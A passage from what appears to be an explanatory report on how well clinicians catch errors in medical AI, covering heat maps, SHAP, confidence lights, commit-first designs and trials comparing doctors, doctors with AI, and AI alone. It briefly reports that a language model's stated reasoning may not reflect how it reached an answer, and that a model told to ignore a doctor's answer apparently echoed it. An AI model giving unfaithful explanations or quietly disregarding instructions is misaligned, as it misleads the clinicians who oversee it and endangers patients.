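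Explanations might also make clinicians less likely to ignore good advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who did not. Amann and colleagues suggested that dispatchers would have complied more if the software had given reasons. But nobody has established why they disregarded the alerts, many of which were false.

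An explanation that only makes clinicians more willing to follow advice will help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong. To improve review, an explanation has to help clinicians distinguish right advice from wrong advice.

### What each aid can reveal and hide

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. It can reveal that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the ribs, but it doesn't show how the model interpreted the parts it used. Pneumonia and fluid from heart failure can both whiten the base of a lung, so a map that highlights this area would look equally sensible with either diagnosis.

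Some maps are also only approximations. One common method, LIME, fits a simpler model to imitate the original on cases similar to the one being explained, and then explains the simpler model. Hildt cites a study in which three networks classified brain scans for Alzheimer's disease with similar accuracy, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A doctor looking at one map could not tell whether the networks had used different regions or LIME had described some of the networks badly.

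For a risk score, the software can list the inputs that contributed most. A method called SHAP starts from the average score and divides the difference between that average and the patient's score among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change it makes when added to the others, taken over every order in which they could be added. For the bypass patient's sepsis score of 41, the result might be:

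10 (average) + 9 (blood pressure) + 8 (lactate) + 5 (heart rate) + 4 (temperature) + 3 (white cell count) + 2 (all other inputs) = 41

With this list, the doctor would quickly find the faulty blood pressure. She could not correct the score just by subtracting that reading's 9 points, which would bring it to 32, below the threshold of 35. His correct pressure was 104/58, not the average, and the shares for lactate and heart rate may also depend on the blood pressure. The list would not show that his adrenaline infusion could explain the lactate. If nobody had charted his oxygen mask, the missing value would probably be included in "all other inputs".

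A confidence level can help the doctor spot cases that are difficult for the model, but it does not help with errors made at high confidence. A model that has learned a bad rule may report its highest confidence when a patient fits that rule perfectly. The model that associates age with pneumonia could diagnose pneumonia with high confidence in a 95-year-old who has heart failure.

A doctor can use citations to check whether a source exists and supports the claim, but they will not show her evidence that the model left out, such as a later trial in which the recommended drug harmed patients with kidney disease.

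A doctor may notice a false fact or a step that does not follow in a language model's written reasoning. But, as Ashoo warned, the stated reasons may not be how the model reached its answer. A model could choose pneumonia because of the patient's age and then write a persuasive paragraph about fever and cough. A doctor could check every sentence of that paragraph without finding the bad rule that produced the answer.

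### Heat maps that should have given the model away

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the hopeful argument in an experiment that JAMA published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

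Participants were 73% accurate on two cases that came without AI. Six other cases came with AI predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
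| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought these flaws were obvious and expected participants to notice them.

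Heat maps were associated with a gain of 1.5 points for the standard model and 2.2 for the biased one. The 2.2-point gain was not statistically significant. Clinicians should have recovered most of the 11 points they lost if they had used the maps to recognise and discard the biased predictions. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

The participants were not radiologists, and some may not have understood what a bright patch over a bone implied. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. The experiment was also an online survey, so the participants had no patient to examine.

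*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, argues that explanations can impair error detection and that developers should instead make outputs easier to verify. It cites the 9.1-point loss in Jabbour's experiment, but the loss was larger among participants who saw no heat maps. The experiment therefore shows that the maps failed to protect clinicians, not that they did harm.

### Later tests of image explanations

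Researchers have since tested image explanations in other specialties. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated such explanations. Explanations increased trust in 73% of the studies that measured trust directly, and clinicians considered them useful in 91% of those that measured usefulness directly.

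Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The evidence is also weak, because about two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% at high risk of bias.

Some of the larger experiments they describe support Jabbour's result. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists and found that neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons classify brain tumours on scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% with an added heat map, a further increase that could be due to chance. The surgeons changed some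 decisions after seeing the map, and 31% of those changes were for the worse.

More detailed explanations can make clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions. The clinicians found the more detailed explanations harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses with them than with the simplest AI display.

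AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a contrary result. When researchers manipulated the AI's output, the least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7% of cases with standard AI and 20.0% with heat maps. About one in five manipulated cases still misled readers overall. The heat maps came after a phase with standard AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement. These readers were also radiologists, who may have been better than Jabbour's hospital clinicians at seeing when a map highlighted the wrong thing.

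In experiments that use an AI's real mistakes, the cases it got wrong may also be harder for physicians. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that physicians did worse on these cases even when they had not seen the AI's prediction. Their accuracy on them was about the same whether they had heat maps, a checking design based on retrieval, the prediction alone or no AI at all. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers therefore have to compare physicians with and without it on the same wrong outputs.

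Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that make clinicians compare possibilities. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another experiment, they showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved both their accuracy and their judgement of when to trust the system. Both groups were small. The most rigorous study in favour of such explanations had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and the main gains were in understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than in errors caught.

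### Written reasons from a language model

Written explanations can lead doctors to rely too much on AI. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found this effect when 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with several kinds of explanation.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group had no AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct.

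| Format of the advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant gain over no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify errors. Their results support this compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not compared with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the step-by-step format as with a bare diagnosis, and the step-by-step format's advantage came mainly from cases where the advice was correct.

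GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 diagnoses right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format was therefore tested on only four wrong diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant effect, but this excluded some of the cases where the format could have mattered most.

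The list's poor result is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth. They also note that a model's explanations can misrepresent how it reached its decision. In their experiment, though, the step-by-step reasons were flawed whenever the diagnosis was wrong, so a careful reader could have noticed a flaw.

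### Showing what each data source suggests

A system that combines several kinds of data could show a separate conclusion for each, so that the doctor can see whether, for example, the scan and the blood tests agree. The best available test of this idea was outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately.

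The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw that the sources agreed, even if the advice was wrong, but seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

In a real hospital system, agreement between sources may be a good sign and deserve some weight, but sources can also agree because they share a cause. The bypass patient's temperature and white cell count both suggest infection, but the operation could explain both. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling the user what the conflict means for the system's reliability. They have not yet shown that this works, and doctors may handle conflicting evidence better than people pricing cars.

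### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried warning physicians about doubtful advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. A control group saw only the recommendations. The others first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and then a confidence score and a coloured light for each case, based on the average from three language models of different families.

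Lahore University of Management Sciences defined the colours in the trial's registration. Red meant the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant it was at or above that level but below 100%. Green meant complete consensus, but still came with a caution. If the usual accuracy were 90%, confidence ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light.

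Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package helped, but the score combines cases with sound and flawed recommendations. If the signals had no effect on the three sound cases, physicians gained 15.2 points on the flawed ones. If red or orange lights made them doubt good advice and lowered their scores on the sound cases by 4 points, they gained 19.2 points on the flawed ones. The overall score is not enough to tell which happened, or whether the accuracy figure or the light contributed more to the gain.

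A hospital would also need to know how physicians respond when the light is wrong. A false green could make an error more convincing, and a false red could lead them to reject good advice. The 7.6-point average does not measure either effect separately.

False reds would matter more in practice than in the trial, because a hospital's system should be wrong much less than half the time. Suppose that a red light appears for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones:

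| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 350 | 35 |
| Red lights on sound advice | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are correct | 88% | 27% |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 150 | 15 |

With the same light, physicians in the second hospital would find most warnings false and might start to ignore them, as they do other alerts.

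The trial may also have made errors unusually easy for the three models to detect. The researchers planted the errors, so other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar text may well make it too and turn the light green. A better test would use ChatGPT's own mistakes at their natural rate and report results separately for each colour.

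### Committing to a judgement first

Explanations and confidence signals give clinicians information about the system. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, distinguishes them from designs that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves. One such design hides the system's output until the clinician has recorded a judgement. In the intensive-care simulation, for example, doctors chose a dose before they saw the recommendation.

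Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice significantly reduced overreliance without reducing accuracy. Mishra and colleagues cite the same work but add that it required more effort from participants. Committing first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards.

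How much time it takes to require the clinician's own assessment first depends on what the clinician would otherwise have done. A radiologist who already reads every scan in full only has to record a verdict, which at 20 seconds each would add 20 minutes for 60 scans. But if the software is meant to spare doctors a full assessment, requiring one first cancels the time saved. For the ward's 114 sepsis alerts, staff would again need 28.5 hours, at 15 minutes per check. An alert also reveals what the system suspects just by appearing, so the doctor cannot judge the patient without knowing it.

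Karraz and Shahin argue that committing first cannot protect patients when the system raises no alert, because nothing prompts a request for the physician's judgement. This is true of a sepsis score running in the background, but a mammography clinic could require a verdict on every image before showing any marks, including images the tool left unmarked. This might prevent many omission errors, since when the readers in Chen's study worked without the tool, they found most of the cancers it had missed.

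However, judging first does not seem to help clinicians notice that a system is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only three of the 24 physicians who judged first reported a decline in reliability without prompting, the same number as in the group that saw the AI's output first.

Patients may still like physicians to assess them before looking at the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician in the scenario worked in that order.

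### What training can be expected to do

Training could address the weakness Jabbour described, by teaching clinicians what a heat map means and what a bad one looks like. It should include a test, because clinicians overestimate how well they understand these displays. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood AI outputs better than they did.

There is little evidence that general courses help doctors catch errors. Wrong recommendations still misled many of the trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the later trial, both groups had at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, so the 7.6-point difference came from the signals, not the course. The difference also suggests that the training had left room for improvement.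 Neither trial included untrained physicians, so neither could measure the effect of training.

### Which aids have evidence behind them

The traffic-light package has the best evidence for helping physicians review a language model's diagnoses, but that evidence comes only from written cases in which half the advice was wrong. Step-by-step reasons improved radiologists' accuracy on published cases, but mostly didn't help them reject more errors than a diagnosis alone did. Asking clinicians to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice is reasonable where they already make a full assessment, as in reading scans, but poorly suited to frequent alerts. The evidence for heat maps as a safeguard is weak, and training has not yet been shown to improve review.

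Very little of this evidence comes from actual patient care. Only four of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, Carlile and colleagues found that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw AI predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. But in another, Liu and colleagues found that explanations shown in real time improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. A hospital that adopts any of these aids should therefore test it on its own staff, and count the good advice they reject as well as the errors they catch.

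## Whether a doctor with AI does better than either alone

A doctor who misses many of a system's errors may still be more accurate with it than without it. Doing better than the system alone is harder, because she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. If a doctor corrects half of its ten errors and changes nothing else, they get 95 right. If she also overrules five of its correct answers, the total falls back to 90. If the system is right in 98 cases, correcting half its errors gains one case, and one mistaken change cancels that gain. As systems improve, a doctor's contribution depends more on knowing something about the patient that the system does not.

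### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. Rajpurkar, who argues for separate roles, is a co-author. The radiologists judged chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

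Everyone saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which estimates the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change how an image should be interpreted. For example, a white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if there is no cough.

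Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to assess every patient, and measured accuracy as agreement with the panel's average opinion.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, with an AUROC of 0.85. A statistical formula that optimally combined each radiologist's unaided judgement with the AI's prediction reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore knew something useful that the AI did not, and a doctor who combined the two properly would have been more accurate than either alone.

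Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the participants' probability estimates and the AI's by 18%. But on average the participants were no more accurate with the predictions than without them, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when it gave a middling one. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident, and usually right, that there was no abnormality.

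CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer model might have helped more. The participants also had little practice with it beyond 50 example patients. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because bonus payments for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

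A patient has a 10% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. The odds are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it, which is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a finding by how many times more common it is among people with the disease than among people without it. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability.

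The doctor sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 3:

1/9 × 3 = 1/3, which is a probability of 25%

The AI then reports a finding with a ratio of 6. If the two findings are independent, meaning that each is equally informative whether or not one knows the other, the doctor can multiply again:

1/3 × 6 = 2, which is 67%

But suppose that the AI's finding rests on the same shadow plus a faint texture the doctor cannot see. The ratio of 6 then measures the strength of the shadow and the texture together. The doctor has already counted the shadow, so only 6 ÷ 3 = 2 is new:

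1/3 × 2 = 2/3, which is 40%

A doctor who multiplies by the full 6 has counted the shadow twice and overstates the probability by 27 points.

Now suppose she also distrusts the AI and gives it half its proper weight. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the natural way to halve the weight of a finding is to halve its logarithm. That is the same as taking the square root of the ratio. The square root of 6 is about 2.45:

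1/3 × 2.45 = 0.82, which is 45%

Her distrust has cancelled most of the double counting, and she ends up close to the correct 40%. She was lucky, however, as the same habit gives poor results with other evidence:

| What the AI's finding rests on | AI's likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Doctor who gives it half weight and assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent of the doctor's | 6 | 67% | 45% |
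| The doctor's evidence and something more | 6 | 40% | 45% |
| Only the doctor's evidence | 3 | 25% | 37% |

In the last row, the AI has detected only the shadow, so its finding should not change her mind. She still raises her estimate by 12 points, even though she gives the AI only half weight.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the real weights by comparing what the same radiologist said about the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted this equation:

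log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(doctor's own odds)

If the AI's evidence and the radiologist's are independent, both should get a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own view, a pattern called automation neglect. With a weight of 0.26, an AI finding that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only about 1.6. In the example, a doctor who used both estimated weights would arrive at a probability of 38%. The correct answer is 67% if the evidence is independent and 40% if the AI's evidence already includes the doctor's.

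Neglect alone could not have made radiologists less accurate, because a radiologist who counts only what is new in the AI's prediction, but gives it too little weight, still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. The harm in the middle of the range therefore needs another explanation, and the version of the model in which radiologists also assumed independence fitted the data much better than the versions in which they did not.

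The clearest sign is that radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. A radiologist who has already seen a suspicious patch should expect a high number from the AI if the patch is real, so a prediction of 30% is mildly reassuring. It may look like evidence for the abnormality because the abnormality is usually rarer than that.

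In about 23% of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading pointed radiologists in the wrong direction, and the AI raised the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In 25%, it pointed them in the right direction with no risk of overshooting, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the other 52%, where overshooting was possible, the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by their share of assessments, these changes nearly cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct the mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

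### A language model and two physicians in the emergency department

The AI in that experiment was only somewhat better than the radiologists. Language models may now have a larger lead over physicians in diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced internal medicine physicians on 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At three stages, the model and the physicians each read the text of the patient's record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The team did not tidy the records first, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*.

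Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

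At triage, when the least information was available, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By the time of admission, its lead was only two patients, which could easily be chance. The scoring also involved some judgement, since the two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

Neither physician could see how ill the patient looked, press on the abdomen or ask another question, as they normally would. The model benefited from work done at the bedside, because by the second stage an emergency doctor had chosen what to ask, examined the patient and written down what seemed important. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, makes this point in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026). He thinks language models are very good at combining information that a physician has selected, but poor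 at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining a patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or calling other people to investigate. His co-author Arjun Manrai adds, in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, that doctors have to interpret X-rays and heart tracings.

The task was also narrower than emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment immediately and where the patient should go next, and a doctor can get these right without knowing the diagnosis. Rodman would use such a model to monitor the records for signs that a doctor is going wrong. The study could not test this use because no doctor saw the model's answers.

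### Newer systems

By late 2026 o1 is an old model, and newer systems have larger leads over doctors. MIRA, described in *Nature* by Jakob Kather and colleagues, is an agent that can question a patient, order tests and prescribe treatment inside an isolated copy of a hospital record system. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed team of residents and specialists. Another AI played the patient and revealed only what the real record contained.

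Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, one of whom looks for flaws in the diagnosis the others favour. In one case, a patient kept falling and had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. Ordinary GPT-5 pursued nerve disease. MAI-DxO linked the symptoms to earlier stomach surgery and a diet with almost no fruit, and ordered the vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the system solved about 83% of 304 difficult published cases, while doctors who could look things up solved about 36%. The doctors were generalists (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026), and in a hospital they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist.

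AI's lead over physicians extends beyond rare diseases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with several models on 150 simulated primary-care cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 90 out of 100 for its choice of tests, compared with 67 for the physicians, and 87 for initial treatment, compared with 61. Graders rated 20.7% of the physicians' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% of Claude's.

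The difference was smaller with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE interviewed people with urgent complaints at a primary care clinic before they saw their doctor. Its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors', although it had only a text chat and no access to the patients' records. This is the result closest to ordinary care so far, though a system with more information might have done better.

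In *JAMA* in September 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued that AI working independently will probably do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors with AI. They think human involvement lowers the AI's performance. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies they cite were simulations and that others contradict their conclusion, according to 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Even a large difference between AI alone and doctors alone would not show how well doctors do with AI, which has to be tested in a trial where they use it.

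### Doctors working with language models

The early trials supported Emanuel and Khosla's view. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it (medians of 41% and 34%) and about as well as GPT-4 alone (42%). When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same treatment cases to an early version of o1, it scored 89% by itself.

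One proposed reason for the weak results in diagnosis was that the physicians did not know how to question the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to address this by instructing GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then show where the two agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the case with the model before giving a final answer.

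Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored significantly higher with the AI in either order, and neither order differed significantly from the AI alone. The trial therefore does not show that doctors with the AI do better or worse than the AI alone.

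Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gain, because the 2024 trial used the same cases and both unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone scored nearly the same in it as in the new trial. This is plausible, but the doctors differed too, since 32% of participants in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. The 75% baseline also came from the first answers of doctors who could revise them after seeing the AI's opinion. Some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look, which the researchers could have measured by asking another group to revise without AI.

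The order did matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on these than doctors who saw it second. GPT-4 was usually right on these cases, so doctors who leaned on it gained, despite the advice to commit to a judgement first. The trial did not plant errors in the AI's advice, but seeing the AI first would probably make bad advice more persuasive too.

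In the other order, doctors went first and pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to ignore them while it formed its opinion. But in a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. Everett and colleagues think that the doctor's answer influenced the model. If so, its agreement with the doctor was weak evidence, as in the last row of the odds table, where the AI's finding rests only on the doctor's evidence. A doctor who takes such agreement as independent confirmation becomes more confident for no good reason. A hospital could avoid this by having the software record its opinion before it receives the doctor's.

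A specialised, certified AI tool did no better than conventional search tools in a 2026 trial of 82 physicians at seven hospitals, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, then revised their answers with either the AI or conventional tools. Their first choice was right in 22.2% of cases before using the AI and 33.3% afterwards. With conventional tools, it rose from 23.3% to 35.0%. The AI group took 94 seconds per case and the other group took 206. A busy clinic would benefit from similar accuracy in less than half the time, though that is a different benefit from catching more errors.

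### How doctors can rely on AI too much and too little

Mammogram readers who used an AI tool found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than readers did without it, so they seem to have relied on it too much. Yet the radiologists in Agarwal's study gave an AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. These findings seem to conflict but can be reconciled.

Part of the explanation is that a small shift in probability can change a decision. Suppose a radiologist recalls any woman whose chance of cancer she puts above 10%. She puts one patient at 12%, then sees that the tool has marked nothing, a result with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. At full weight, this would lower her estimate to about 4%. At a weight of 0.26, it lowers it only to 9%, but that is still below her threshold, so she doesn't recall the patient. If the patient has cancer, an experiment that counts decisions will correctly record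 this as automation bias, even though an experiment that measures probabilities will also correctly record that the radiologist gave the tool too little weight.

The studies also select different cases. Researchers who plant errors in the AI's output focus on cases where any movement towards the AI does harm. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all cases, including the roughly one quarter in which radiologists moved in the right direction but not far enough. A doctor who gives every output the same modest weight will follow some bad advice and underuse some good advice. To do better, she needs to know which outputs contain something she has not already considered.

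Physicians also differ in how often they accept an AI's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they read over 100,000 scans with an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Overall, radiologists rejected 30% of flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year.

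This fall could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable or that they had stopped checking, and agreement rates cannot show which. Follow-up scans provide only limited evidence. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. Some of the radiologists may have been wrong initially, but treatment could also have dissolved the clot. Doctors at the Haifa emergency department increasingly left their tool unopened, so their average reliance on it fell while the radiologists' rose.

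### What an average gain hides

In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion after giving their own improved their score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Scores rose on average, but the patients in the 12 cases would have been better off if their doctor had not consulted the AI. The scores do not measure how serious these losses were. A lost point might mean a less specific diagnosis or a poorer choice of next test. Everett and colleagues say that a safety assessment would have to estimate how often such losses occur and how likely they are to harm a patient.

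A low rate of losses can also reflect the AI's accuracy more than reviewers' ability to catch its errors. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.3 times as high with AI as without it, and only 32 diagnoses, or 0.6%, went from right to wrong. But the model was right in 97.7% of cases, so participants had few chances to be misled. If they read each case equally often, they saw a wrong output about 120 times, and up to a quarter of those outputs may have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. With a less accurate model, the same pathologists could have done much worse.

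Average results also hide differences between doctors. In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI. A hospital might want to give the predictions only to those who benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain. Radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy tended to gain more, perhaps because they knew when they needed help.

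## Whether some cases can be left to the system

If doctors are bad at combining an AI's evidence with their own, a hospital could instead divide the work between them and the AI. One way is Rajpurkar and Topol's case allocation, described by RSNA, in which software clears normal scans on its own. Other arrangements keep a clinician on every case but change how many clinicians review it, or when.

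| Arrangement | What the AI does | What clinicians do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Reports the cases it classes as normal | Read the rest |
| Choosing the number of readers | Scores the risk in each case | One reads a low-risk case, two read a high-risk one |
| Delayed sign-off | Questions the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan | A physician approves or changes the draft later |
| Second check | Looks for findings the doctor missed | Decide first, then reconsider the cases it flags |

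### When a review pays

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and L the harm avoided by catching it. Reviewing costs c in staff time. The reviewer may also reject correct advice, with probability r, and cause harm R by doing so. Review pays if

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·r·R

The factor (1 − p) is the chance that the advice is correct, since only then can a reviewer wrongly reject it.

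Suppose that reviewers catch half of all errors, that catching an error prevents 100 units of harm, and that each review carries a burden of 0.2 units. Suppose also that they reject 10% of correct outputs and that each of these rejections causes 5 units of harm.

| Chance that the output is wrong | Harm prevented per review | Cost per review |
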